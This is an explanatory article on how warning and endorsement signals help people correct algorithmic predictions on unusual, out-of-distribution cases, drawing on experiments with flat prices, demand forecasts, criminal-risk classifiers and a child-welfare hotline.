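# Warnings and endorsements for people who use algorithmic predictions on unusual cases

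## How can an unusual case mislead a person who works with an algorithm?

Many people use an algorithm's predictions to make decisions. A doctor may read a scan alongside a computed risk score, and a shop manager may use a demand forecast to order stock. The person can accept the prediction or change it. When a case is unlike those in the algorithm's data, the prediction may be far off, and the person may see no reason to change it. Warnings and endorsements are short signals on individual cases that indicate whether the algorithm handles that kind of case well.

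A model of flat prices shows the difficulty on a small scale. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, took sales from 2013 to 2015 on New York's Upper West Side and fitted a linear regression, a formula that adds a fixed sum for each unit of each feature. With rounded coefficients it reads:

Price = $350,000 × number of bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

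The formula is crude but explains 82% of the variance in prices. For a flat with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, it gives a price of $1,516,000. It would give $816,000 for the same flat with one bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms add $700,000. The researchers invented this flat, so there is no sale price to compare with the prediction. But their data also included a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms that sold for about $649,000, and the formula priced it $541,000 too high.

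### Why the formula fails and the output looks normal

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute the error to the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, which the formula does not include. Adding the number of bedrooms as a feature does not fix the error. Their larger model, which included bedrooms among its eight features, gave the invented flat the same rounded price. The model adds up a separate amount for each feature, so it has no term for the combination of three bathrooms and one bedroom.

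The $350,000 probably also reflects more than the value of a bathroom. Participants saw twenty ordinary flats, of which five had two bathrooms, and those five all had two or three bedrooms. In data like these, a second bathroom is partly a sign of a bigger and better home, so the coefficient includes some of the value of the home's other features. This does no harm as long as homes with more bathrooms also have those features.

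More elaborate models run into the same trouble. Lecture notes on data mining from Carnegie Mellon University describe linear regression as a search for the best straight-line approximation to a relation that may really be curved. Which line is best depends on where the cases lie. Extrapolation, meaning the use of the line where there were few cases or none, is safe only if the true relation happens to continue in the same way. And the fitting procedure has little reason to get rare cases right, because of how errors add up:

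Average error = the sum, over all kinds of case, of (share of that kind) × (average error on that kind)

Suppose that one flat in 10,000 has one bedroom and three bathrooms, and that the formula is off by $500,000 on each of these flats. These errors add $50 to the average error. If the data include no such flats, they add nothing. A model can therefore have an excellent average record but be useless on a particular kind of case, and nobody could tell this from the record.

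The output won't show that the case is unusual either. The formula turns any two numbers into a price, and $1,516,000 is an ordinary price for the neighbourhood. It is close to the $1,580,000 that the formula gives for a flat with two bedrooms, two bathrooms and 1,140 square feet, where the error was $170,000. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) notes that conventional software often stops or raises an alert when it receives input of the wrong type, while machine-learning systems "tend to fail silently".

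### Inliers, outliers and reliance

An *inlier* is a case whose features resemble the training data, the examples the algorithm learned from. An *outlier* is a case whose features lie outside those data, or in a part of them with few examples. Computer scientists often call outliers "out-of-distribution". In *Warnings and Endorsements*, the central experimental study of these signals, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues add the word *fringelier* for a case with features only marginally outside the range of the training data. A case can also be an outlier because of how its features combine, even if each feature is ordinary. For example, one bedroom and 726 square feet are each ordinary for a flat, and three bathrooms are ordinary for a large one, but a flat with all three features is unusual.

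No sharp line separates inliers from outliers. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, illustrate this with photographs at rising levels of brightness. An image classifier labels 94% of the unaltered pictures correctly, 80% at a brightness factor of two, 55% at three and 38% at four, and no single step marks where the pictures became outliers. The line is even harder to draw when cases have many features. An example in the Carnegie Mellon University notes has a billion cases, spread evenly over features that each run from 0 to 1, and counts those within 0.005 of the midpoint on every feature. With one feature there are ten million such cases, with four there are about ten, and with ten there are almost certainly none. When data have many features, nearly every new case is some distance from anything in the training set, so whoever designs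 a signal has to choose how distant a case must be to count as an outlier.

A *warning* is a signal that a particular case is an outlier or that the prediction for it may be unreliable. An *endorsement* is a signal that a particular case is an inlier or that the prediction for it is likely to be reliable.

The signals are supposed to change the person's *adjustment*, which is the person's final prediction *h* minus the algorithm's prediction *m*. If *b* is the best prediction possible with the available information, the ideal adjustment is *b* − *m*, and the person's deviation from the optimal prediction is |*h* − *b*|.

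For the real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the ideal adjustment was about −$541,000, if the sale price can stand in for *b*. A person who leaves the formula's $1,190,000 unchanged shows *over-reliance*, which means following the algorithm when it is wrong. *Under-reliance* means departing from the algorithm when it is right. For a flat with two bedrooms, two bathrooms and 1,240 square feet, the formula predicts $1,680,000, which is within $20,000 of the sale price, so a person who subtracts $200,000 makes the prediction worse. A person who adjusts every prediction by about the same amount, which DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues call naïve adjusting, can make both mistakes.

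### When the whole mix of cases changes

Outliers can turn up one at a time, or a change in the population can bring them in numbers. In a *covariate shift* the inputs change while the relation between inputs and outcome stays the same. Rabanser and colleagues write it as

*q*(*x*, *y*) = *q*(*x*) *p*(*y* | *x*)

Here *q*(*x*) is the new mix of inputs, which replaces the old mix *p*(*x*), and *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability of outcome *y* given inputs *x*, which stays the same. Suppose a developer converts a row of small hotels into one-bedroom flats with several bathrooms each. Buyers value every type of flat as they did before, and the pricing formula is no less accurate on any type. Its average error still rises, because more of the flats it prices are now of a type it always priced poorly.

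This differs from *concept drift*, where the relation between the features and the outcome changes. The Carnegie Mellon University notes give the example of Google Flu Trends, which estimated how common flu was from web searches. It stopped working after the link between searching for certain words and having the flu changed. A warning based only on features would miss this kind of failure, because the features can look ordinary.

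A covariate shift is also different from an outlier. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that an outlier may come from a sparse region of the same distribution that produced the training data. Shifts are often harmless. Rabanser and colleagues note that distributions move constantly in practice, frequently with little effect on accuracy. Their tests compare whole samples, so they cannot show whether the single case a person has to decide about falls inside or outside the training distribution.

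### Unusual input, wrong prediction, low confidence

An unusual input, a wrong prediction and low confidence can each occur without the other two, so a person who assumes that one implies another can be misled. Whether an input is unusual depends on the training data. Whether a prediction is wrong depends on the model and the truth. Guérin and colleagues define a model's scope as the set of inputs that it answers correctly, and two models with the same training data can have different scopes. Confidence is a number that the model computes. In a classifier, it is usually the highest of the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible labels.

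A classifier can label an unusual input correctly. In a set of photographs brightened by Guérin and colleagues, the classifier fails on most pictures at the highest setting, but it still labels one picture of a cat "cat". The confidence attached to such an answer is close to arbitrary. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) observe in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* that several models trained on the same data may disagree about the same unusual input, with the usual measure of uncertainty low in one, high in another and anywhere in between in the rest. When the answer is correct and the uncertainty happens to be low, the only thing wrong is that the input is unusual.

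A wrong prediction on an ordinary input is just as easy to find. The pricing formula values a 788-square-foot flat with one bedroom and one bathroom at $878,000, which is $292,000 too low. The flat's size and layout are ordinary. The formula gives no confidence score, but *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (2023) describes an error of this kind made with very high confidence. A classifier got a skin image wrong even though the data had not shifted. The image was deep inside the cluster of benign ones, which may point to a fault in the dataset.

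An algorithm can also report low confidence when the input is ordinary and its answer is acceptable. Li and colleagues discuss photographs that contain objects from several of a classifier's categories. The classifier divides its probability among several labels, more than one of which is correct. Mukhoti and colleagues built a collection of ambiguous handwritten digits to isolate the same effect. They call uncertainty that comes from ambiguity or noise in the case itself *aleatoric*, and uncertainty that comes from a lack of training data *epistemic*. More training data reduces only epistemic uncertainty, so a scrawl halfway between a 4 and a 9 stays ambiguous however many digits the model is trained on.

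An unusual case should worry a user most when the algorithm gives a wrong answer with high confidence. Li and colleagues explain that a classifier trained to separate cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one of them if the picture contains a feature that distinguishes cats from dogs. The classifier can only choose between those two labels. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) showed in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a common type of neural network is almost always highly confident about inputs far from its training data.

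The reason resembles the trouble with the bathrooms. A ReLU network is made up of linear pieces. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) explains that as an input is multiplied by a larger and larger number *t*, a single linear piece eventually describes the whole network. From there, the gap between the scores of two labels generally grows in proportion to *t*. The last step converts scores into probabilities, so the growing gap pushes the leading label's probability towards 100%.

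Engineers have begun to build these distinctions into safety equipment. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to monitor software that finds the runway in camera images during landing. Separate monitors would check for conditions the system wasn't meant for, images unlike the training data, and signs in the model's internal state or output that it is about to make a mistake.

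### What the person can add

A warning helps only if the person can then improve on the algorithm's prediction. Most adults could do so for the flat with three bathrooms, because they know from general knowledge that someone with one bedroom has little use for a third bathroom. No amount of ordinary sales data would have put that knowledge into the formula. The person may also know facts about the case that the model never receives, such as a view or a leaking roof. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (2022) gives the same two conditions for a useful adjustment: a deficient forecast, or important domain knowledge that the algorithm lacks.

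But a case that is unusual for the algorithm is often unusual for the person too. Few people have priced a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms, so a person may be sure that $1,516,000 is too much but have very little idea whether the right figure is $800,000 or $1,200,000. People also adjust predictions for bad reasons. The review *Forecasting* (2020) reports that human changes to computer forecasts can add valuable information, but that people also see systematic patterns in random movements and adjust to match them. Some adjust to feel the forecast is theirs, or to justify their role.

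*Human Learning about AI* (2024) examines the hypothesis that people predict where an algorithm will fail by what humans find hard. Human difficulty is a poor guide, since language models have failed to count the letter "r" in "strawberry", which a child can do. A person who relies on it will distrust the algorithm on cases that people find hard and trust it on cases that look easy, regardless of where it actually errs. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, also distinguish mistaken beliefs from reduced effort. Someone may ignore a good prediction because they overrate their own information, or may stop examining the case because the prediction looks confident.

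### Two ways for a signal to act

A signal can change what a person notices. Somebody working through a long list of flats may read "three bathrooms" without comparing it with "one bedroom". A message that points out the odd combination, like the one in the apartment experiments of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, adds no new fact, because both numbers are already on the screen. It prompts the person to compare them, and the person can then use ordinary knowledge of flats to judge the case.

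A signal can also change what the person believes about the algorithm's error. They may have noticed the bathrooms at once but assumed that the model had allowed for them. A message that the model had few such flats to learn from corrects this assumption. The person then expects a larger distance between *m* and *b*, which gives them a reason to move further from the algorithm's figure. But the message doesn't show whether the figure is too high or too low, and a person who can't tell is no better able to correct it, even after learning that it may be off by half a million dollars.

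Depending on its wording, one message can both direct a person's attention and change their belief about the prediction. "Unusual number of bathrooms for one bedroom" draws attention to a specific feature, while "this prediction may be unreliable" affects only belief. Endorsements have to rely mostly on belief, since an inlier has no odd feature to point out. They are meant to give the person a reason to leave a good prediction alone. For the flat with one bedroom, one bathroom and 788 square feet, an endorsement of its features as ordinary would be accurate, but it would discourage the person from adding the $292,000 missing from the prediction.

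## Do people correct an algorithm more when the case is unusual?

In some settings, people depart further from an algorithm when a case is unusual. In the experiment that tested this most directly, however, their corrections on usual and unusual cases were too similar. Calling them too similar requires a standard for how much people should correct, which DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues provide in *Warnings and Endorsements* with what they call a bias adjustment framework.

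### How large the adjustment should be

The framework assumes that the kind of case predicts part of the algorithm's error. As before, *m* is the algorithm's prediction and *b* is the best prediction possible. Let *e*(in) be the average of *m* − *b* on inliers and *e*(out) the average on outliers, so that a positive number means the algorithm tends to predict too high. If the person knows only which kind of case it is, the best adjustments are:

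On an inlier: −*e*(in)

On an outlier: −*e*(out)

Algorithms usually err more on outliers, so the adjustment should usually be larger there. Naïve adjusting pulls the two adjustments together.

Here is an invented example. An algorithm forecasts sales, and its forecasts are always 10 units too high on inliers and 50 units too high on outliers. Four cases in five are inliers. A person who always subtracts 20 ends up 10 units too low on each inlier and 30 units too high on each outlier, so the average deviation is

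0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 14

Other habits give other results:

| What the person subtracts | Deviation on inliers | Deviation on outliers | Average deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 50 | 18 |
| Always 10 | 0 | 40 | 8 |
| Always 20 | 10 | 30 | 14 |
| Always 30 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 15 on inliers, 35 on outliers | 5 | 15 | 7 |
| 10 on inliers, 50 on outliers | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Always subtracting 20 doesn't make forecasts for inliers more accurate, because they go from 10 too high to 10 too low. Always subtracting 30 is worse than leaving the algorithm's forecasts alone. The best fixed amount is 10, but it leaves forecasts for outliers 40 units too high. Even partly distinguishing between the two, by subtracting 15 for inliers and 35 for outliers, works better than any fixed amount.

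Checking the person's average adjustment would not reveal the problem. The algorithm's forecasts are 18 units too high on average, so someone who subtracts 18 from every forecast makes the right adjustment on average but is still off by 8 units on each inlier and 32 on each outlier. Telling this person to trust the algorithm more or less won't fix this, because a smaller adjustment everywhere helps on inliers and hurts on outliers, and a larger one does the reverse.

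### People who saw both kinds of case

In their first experiment, conducted online, DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues compared people who saw a mixture of inliers and outliers with people who saw only inliers or only outliers. Those who saw the mixture deviated from the optimal prediction by 143% to 176% more than the other groups.

The groups that saw only one kind of case are there to rule out a simpler explanation, that people are just bad at judging how far off an algorithm is on outliers. If that were the reason, the people who saw only outliers should have done badly too. People who see only one kind of case can use a single adjustment, such as the 50 units in the invented example. People who see both kinds need two adjustments and have to know which one to use for each case. The extra deviation measures how much worse people do because of this added demand.

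The deviation could have several causes. People may not notice which cases are outliers, or may notice but not realise that the algorithm does worse on them. Lack of practice could also contribute, because people who see both kinds of case in a session of fixed length get fewer of each to learn from. But it is unlikely to be the only cause, since signals that marked the cases reduced the deviation in a later experiment.

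The percentages also compare the mixed group with people who had an easier job and may have come close to the optimum. If those people's deviation was small, a modest absolute increase would be a large percentage increase. The result is strong evidence that people distinguish too little between the two kinds of case, but it doesn't measure the loss in a workplace, which depends on how far apart *e*(in) and *e*(out) are and how often outliers occur.

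### Giving the algorithm the same weight every time

Most people who use an algorithm also have a view of their own, and sometimes they know facts that the algorithm lacks. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, studied how people combine the two. All three also worked on *Warnings and Endorsements*. They proposed that people average their own prediction *u* with the algorithm's prediction *m*, and use much the same weight *w* whether or not they know anything useful:

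*h* = *w* × *m* + (1 − *w*) × *u*

They call this naïve advice weighting. Suppose a manager orders umbrellas for two shops. The algorithm predicts sales of 100 at each, which is the best prediction given its information. The manager would guess 130 for each shop in a normal week, but also knows that a festival will add 60 sales at one of them. The manager therefore predicts 190 for the festival shop and 130 for the other, while the best predictions are 160 and 100.

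With equal weights, the manager orders 145 for the festival shop, which is 15 too few, and 115 for the other shop, which is 15 too many. The manager had useful knowledge only about the festival shop. The correct weight on the algorithm would have been 1/3 for that shop and 1 for the other.

The manager did adjust more for the festival, by 45 against 15. This follows from the formula, which can be rearranged as

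*h* − *m* = (1 − *w*) × (*u* − *m*)

A person who gives an algorithm the same weight in every case will still adjust its prediction more when their own view is further from it. So a larger adjustment on an unusual case doesn't prove that the person judged the algorithm less reliable there, because they may only have disagreed with it more.

In the first experiment of Balakrishnan and colleagues, participants predicted demand for 20 products while seeing the algorithm's predictions. Naïve advice weighting raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%. A second experiment tried feature transparency, which means showing people what information the algorithm uses. Prediction error fell by 25%, even though participants couldn't see how the algorithm used that information. This makes sense in the umbrella example, since a manager who can see that the algorithm has no festival data knows which fact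 to add.

A third experiment tested an intervention meant to stop people from averaging at all. It encouraged them to use only their private information when deciding how far to depart from the algorithm, and it cut prediction error by 34%. Following this advice, the manager would start from 100 at both shops, add 60 for the festival and get both orders right.

That remedy works well when an algorithm is right about everything it has been able to take into account, but less well for an outlier. The larger apartment-pricing model already had the number of bedrooms, so a person who departs from the algorithm only because of facts it lacks might accept its price for the flat with three bathrooms, unless they count general knowledge of how people use bathrooms as private information.

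Radiologists make a related mistake. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes findings by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, who compared radiologists with an ideal reasoner. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own and failed to allow for the overlap between the two. If a doctor and an algorithm both rely on the same shadow on a scan, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources, and a doctor who ignores this counts the shadow twice. A 2026 fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues also found that people respond too little to AI predictions, chiefly because they are overconfident in their own information.

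### Young defendants and short biographies

These experiments suggest that people should do poorly when outliers are not labeled. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) ran a larger test with more realistic data in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*. They trained simple linear classifiers for three tasks and left one type of case out of the training data each time. The first two tasks were to predict whether a defendant would break the terms of release before trial and whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. The training data for both excluded defendants below their mid-twenties. The third task was to predict a person's profession from an online biography, and its training data excluded short biographies.

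For each task, the researchers recruited 1,296 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Each person judged ten inliers and ten outliers. The human accuracy figures below come from a group that worked without help.

| Task | Outliers | Algorithm's accuracy, inliers to outliers | Unaided people's accuracy, inliers to outliers | Agreement with the algorithm on outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
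| Breaking the terms of release | Defendants under 25 | 68.4% to 55.0% | 60.9% to 55.9% | About 10 points lower |
| Reoffending within two years | Defendants under 26 | 65.5% to 56.1% | 60.0% to 54.5% | About 10 points lower |
| Profession | Biographies under 281 characters | 84.1% to 76.6% | 63.5% to 68.4% | Slightly higher, usually by less than 2 points |

In the two tasks about defendants, people agreed with the algorithm less often on the young defendants, for whom it was less accurate. Liu and colleagues suggest that people seemed to recognise that its predictions were more likely to be wrong in those cases.

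But the groups that didn't see the predictions count against this reading. Three of the six groups in each task made their judgements without the algorithm's answers on the screen, and one of those three had no contact with the algorithm at any stage. In the release task, even this group's judgements matched the algorithm's significantly less often when the defendant was young, and these people can't have been correcting predictions they hadn't seen.

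The reoffending task provides stronger evidence of this. All three groups that judged without seeing predictions agreed with the algorithm significantly less on young defendants, but only one of the three groups that saw predictions did. Seeing a prediction may have moved some people's judgments closer to the algorithm's on the cases where it was weakest. This evidence is only suggestive, because a difference can be statistically significant in one group and not in another even when the groups don't really differ.

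In the release task, people agreed less with the algorithm's wrong answers on young defendants, but in every group except the one without any contact with the algorithm, they also agreed less with its correct answers. Much of the change therefore looks like a general drop in agreement with the algorithm on young defendants, with limited ability to pick out its mistakes.

People who can't tell which predictions are wrong can still benefit from changing how much they follow the algorithm overall. On older defendants in the release task, the algorithm was right 68.4% of the time, compared with 60.9% for unaided people, so a person who couldn't spot the wrong predictions would have done best to accept them all. On younger defendants the two were almost level, so that person had little to gain or lose by following the algorithm. On inliers, participants with the algorithm's help did worse than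 the algorithm alone in all three tasks. The gap narrowed on outliers, in part because the algorithm got worse, but people with help did not significantly outperform it in any task.

The result was the opposite for biographies. The algorithm's accuracy fell by about 7 points on short biographies, yet people agreed with it slightly more. The increase was significant only in the group that saw both the algorithm's predictions and highlighted words. Liu and colleagues link this to confidence. In pilot interviews, participants felt more confident with biographies than with defendants, because a biography seemed to contain the information they needed. People may have felt able to overrule the algorithm on long biographies, even when it was right, and may have accepted its answer on short ones because they had too little to go on.

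This explanation fits the agreement figures but fits the accuracy figures poorly, because people without help were more accurate on the short biographies than on the long ones. Perhaps they felt less sure about the short ones despite doing better on them. People may also have seen nothing odd about a short biography. Its length made it an outlier for the algorithm, but people often read short texts, and nothing in the text would suggest that the algorithm had learned only from longer ones.

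Liu and colleagues made the contrast between inliers and outliers unusually sharp. They chose the cut-offs so that the algorithm's accuracy would fall as much as possible, and left no overlap between the two kinds. Real outliers often differ only slightly from the training data, so they should be harder to spot. Participants also had to work out for themselves whether any cases were unlike the training data. Chiang and Yin (2021), in *You'd Better Stop!*, studied what happens when people are aware that the data have shifted.

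### Child-welfare workers and the wrong scores

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used a software fault to study workers at a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide whether reports of possible child abuse or neglect need an investigation. From August 2016, the workers had a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls. When the predicted risk of a child's removal from home was highest, the system also showed a "mandatory" label, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to close the call without an investigation.

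Some of the scores were wrong for a time because database queries returned zeros for families that had a record, and because the people named in a case sometimes changed later. The researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones shown on workers' screens. Their data cover 11,802 calls between January 2015 and December 2017, both before and after the tool was introduced, and exclude calls on which workers had no choice.

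The workers did pay attention to the tool. Among calls that should have received the mandatory label according to the corrected figures, the share investigated rose from 58% before the tool was introduced to 71% afterwards. The overall share of calls investigated stayed at about 45%, so the tool changed which families the workers chose to investigate.

Workers also overrode many of the incorrect scores. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. Later outcomes supported these choices. After visiting the family, social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated calls with an underestimated score in that range, compared with 15% of the others.

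The pattern was weaker for scores that were too high. Workers were noticeably less likely to investigate calls with an inflated score only in the highest range. They investigated 66% of all calls that carried the mandatory label and 57% of those that carried it by mistake. Workers who doubted the label needed a supervisor's approval to override it, which may account for some of these investigations. De-Arteaga and colleagues also describe a study of judges in Maryland who received miscalculated sentencing recommendations. For violent offences, the judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly light and discount those that were mistakenly heavy. So people may correct errors in one direction more readily than in the other.

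Naïve advice weighting could explain why calls with underestimated scores led to more investigations, even if the hotline workers didn't know when the algorithm was wrong. Suppose two calls both display a score of 12, and a worker always gives equal weight to the score and to their own assessment. If the worker assesses one family at 6 and the other at 18, the combined figures are 9 and 15. The worker is then more likely to investigate the second family, whose score is too low, even without suspecting that the score is wrong.

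Among calls that deserved the mandatory label, however, workers investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the displayed risk of removal from home was more than 12 points too low. If they had always given the score the same weight, they should have investigated fewer calls when it was that much too low. Workers seem to have given the score less weight when it was badly wrong, although calls with faulty scores may also have differed in ways the researchers couldn't observe.

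The calls weren't necessarily outliers, either. The algorithm's inputs were false, while the workers could look up the correct records and had heard the call. An outlier is often harder to deal with, because the person and the algorithm may have the same correct facts and the mistake is in how the algorithm combines them. The person then has no other record that shows the prediction is wrong. The hotline study is good evidence that experienced people can override a bad score when they have better information, but much weaker evidence that they can recognise when an algorithm is extrapolating.

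### What helps people tell the cases apart

Professional experience alone doesn't seem to explain the hotline result. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) reports that bad AI predictions tend to make experts across disciplines perform worse. De-Arteaga and colleagues put more emphasis on the conditions at the hotline, where workers still had access to the full records and had learned to make these decisions before the score existed. Workers hired later might not have the same habit of reading the raw data.

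The hotline tool also showed only a score, without reasons or input values. Showing the inputs might have exposed the false zeros, but workers might also have trusted the summary and stopped looking at the original records. The second possibility is a concern, since Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people shown a transparent model were less able to correct its large mistakes, apparently because of information overload.

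People can also adapt when they know how their own skill compares with the algorithm's. In three experiments reported in *Adapting to the algorithm*, Liang, Sloane and colleagues told participants how accurate the algorithm was and gave them training and summary feedback on their own performance. Participants ignored the algorithm when the task was easier and relied on it when the task was harder. They did distinguish between cases, but on the basis of difficulty they could feel themselves. With an outlier, a person has to judge where the algorithm has difficulty, and their own sense of effort is little help with that.

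People can also learn from experience when an algorithm is likely to be right. Li and Steyvers (2026) asked 200 people to predict whether an AI's answers were correct, using the confidence that the AI reported. For some participants the confidence was too high or too low, and for others it was reversed, so that high confidence meant the AI was less likely to be right. Over 50 trials every group got better at this, including the one with the reversed scale. So people can learn to treat an algorithm's outputs differently from case to case, at least when each case has a visible cue and they get plenty of practice.

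People often have little chance to learn from outliers. If one case in a hundred is an outlier, a person who works through 50 cases has about a 60% chance of seeing none. An outlier also comes with no cue to flag it unless somebody has built one, and the person may wait months to learn how the case turned out, or never learn.

Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that without such feedback, people judge a model by how often it agrees with them on cases where they feel confident. Those will often be ordinary cases, on which a good algorithm and a competent person mostly agree. A person can therefore develop well-founded trust in the model and then apply it to an unusual case, where the earlier agreement is little evidence that the model is right.

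People may also judge an algorithm as they would judge a human, a habit that *Human Learning about AI* examines. Users with little experience find an algorithm's performance especially hard to predict, which may be why they judge it this way. The habit is misleading for outliers. A human valuer who prices ordinary flats well would probably think again about a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Somebody who expects a pricing formula to do the same will see no reason to adjust its figure more than usual.

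## How much do warnings and endorsements improve predictions?

If people adjust too evenly because they don't know which cases the algorithm handles badly, marking the cases should help. In the second experiment of *Warnings and Endorsements*, a warning reduced people's deviation from the optimal prediction by 35% on average, an endorsement by 28%, and the two together by 49%.

The warning alerted participants when a case's feature values made it an outlier, and the endorsement when they made it an inlier. Neither signal supplied a correction, so participants still had to work out the direction and size of the algorithm's error. The remedy, which DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues describe as a "simple educational intervention", informs people without changing the algorithm.

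The reductions in deviation from the optimal prediction, |*h* − *b*|, show that people ended up closer to the right answer. A warning could easily make people adjust more without making them more accurate, but this measure grows when a person adjusts the wrong way or overshoots.

### What an unmarked case means

An endorsement appears only on ordinary cases, or inliers, where the algorithm already does fairly well. Naïve adjusting harms predictions on these cases too, because people change them too much, and an endorsement gives people a reason to adjust less. If every inlier has an endorsement, a case without one must be an outlier, so people also have a reason to adjust that prediction more.

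Unlike an endorsement, a warning gives people a reason to adjust predictions more on outliers. A case without a warning must be an inlier, so people can leave its prediction mostly unchanged.

The invented sales algorithm from the previous section can put numbers on this. Its forecasts are 10 units too high on inliers and 50 too high on outliers, and one case in five is an outlier. If a person thinks that a case has probability *q* of being an outlier, the error they should expect is

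10 × (1 − *q*) + 50 × *q* = 10 + 40*q*

Without any signal, *q* is 0.2 and the expected error is 18. An endorsement lowers *q* to 0, so the person should subtract 10. A missing endorsement should raise *q* to 1, and then the person should subtract 50. Someone who underreacts to a missing endorsement, and thinks an unmarked case is as likely to be an inlier as an outlier, subtracts 30. That is 20 units too little, but it is closer to 50 than the 18 they would subtract without any signal.

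When the signals are correct and appear on every case they apply to, a warning and an endorsement give the same information. A perfect reasoner would do equally well with either one or both. Participants in the experiment did better with both than with either alone, which suggests that they didn't fully infer what a missing signal meant.

A person can only learn from a missing signal if they remember that it could have appeared. When one in five cases is an outlier on average, there is about a 33% chance that the first five cases contain no outlier. A person who gets warnings but no endorsements would then see five unmarked cases before finding out what a warning looks like. Clear instructions at the start might solve this problem, but adding endorsements solves it more directly because every case is then marked.

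### How each signal could move the two adjustments

Suppose that without signals a person subtracts 20 from every forecast of the sales algorithm. Their average deviation is 14 units, of which inliers contribute 8 (0.8 × 10) and outliers 6 (0.2 × 30). The table shows one way signals could change this. The adjustments are invented, but they give reductions close to those in the experiment.

| Signals | Subtracted on inliers | Subtracted on outliers | Average deviation | Reduction |
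|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | 14.0 | |
| Warning | 17 | 32 | 9.2 | 34% |
| Endorsement | 16 | 24 | 10.0 | 29% |
| Both | 15 | 34 | 7.2 | 49% |
| Ideal | 10 | 50 | 0 | 100% |

In this example, the warning on outliers changes the adjustment there by 12 units, while the lack of a warning on inliers changes the adjustment by only 3. The endorsement on inliers and the lack of one on outliers each change the adjustment by 4 units. With both signals, the person subtracts 19 units more on outliers than on inliers, but the ideal difference is 40. The average deviation can therefore fall by half while the difference between the two adjustments is still less than half of what it should be.

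Quite different changes would produce the same average, though. Any of these responses to a warning would cut the deviation in the example by 35%:

| Subtracted on inliers | Subtracted on outliers | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 44.5 | Only outliers improved |
| 13.9 | 20 | Only inliers improved |
| 21 | 48.5 | Outliers improved and inliers got slightly worse |

The last row is the most worrying because a person who sees warnings may lose some trust in the algorithm as a whole and change its good predictions more. The average can hide this effect because it also includes the gain on outliers. Whether the effect matters depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A hospital that mainly wants to avoid a few terrible errors might accept slightly worse predictions on routine cases, but a shop that makes thousands of routine forecasts might not.

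The mix of cases also affects which signal looks better. If a person responds perfectly to a signal when it appears and learns nothing when it doesn't, a warning in the example could remove only the 6 units of deviation that come from outliers (43% of the total), while an endorsement could remove the 8 units from inliers (57%). If half the cases were outliers and the person still subtracted 20 in every case, outliers would contribute 15 units and inliers 5, so a warning could remove 75% of the deviation and an endorsement 25%. The warning's lead of seven percentage points in the experiment is therefore weak evidence that warnings would do better in a workplace with a different share of outliers.

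### How much the two signals overlap

The warning alone removed 35% of the deviation, the endorsement alone removed 28%, and the two together removed 49%. That is halfway between the 63% they would have removed if their effects did not overlap and the 35% they would have removed if the warning already achieved everything the endorsement does.

The same figures can be used to separate the effects of the two signals, assuming that neither gets stronger or weaker when the other is present. Either signal alone would have removed the same 35 + 28 − 49 = 14 percentage points of the original deviation. Removing a further 21 points requires the warning, and removing another 14 requires the endorsement.

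Some overlap would appear even if the signals worked independently. Suppose that a warning has a 35% chance of putting right any given unit of deviation and an endorsement has a 28% chance, and that success with one makes success with the other neither more nor less likely. The share left over would be

0.65 × 0.72 = 0.47

In the experiment, 51% remained. The signals therefore overlapped slightly more than independent signals would have, which fits the idea that each one partly reveals what the other would. But sampling error could produce a four-point gap. The shortfall from 63% is much larger and is better evidence that the signals overlap.

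For a system designer, the useful figure may be the gain from adding a second signal. When people already have warnings, adding endorsements reduces the remaining deviation from 65% of its original size to 51%, a cut of about 22%. When they already have endorsements, adding warnings reduces it from 72% to 51%, a cut of about 29%. Both gains would be worth having if a second signal had no drawbacks, but it leaves a mark on every case, which gives people more to read.

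### What remains of the original problem

If the signals worked perfectly, people facing a mixture of cases should do about as well as the groups in the first experiment that saw only one kind. In that experiment, the mixed group's deviation was 2.43 to 2.76 times as large as that of the other groups.

If people in the second experiment would have started from the same position without signals, multiplying by the share that remained gives these estimates:

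| Signals | Deviation relative to people who saw one kind of case | Remaining excess |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.43 to 2.76 times | 143% to 176% |
| Endorsement | 1.75 to 1.99 times | 75% to 99% |
| Warning | 1.58 to 1.79 times | 58% to 79% |
| Both | 1.24 to 1.41 times | 24% to 41% |

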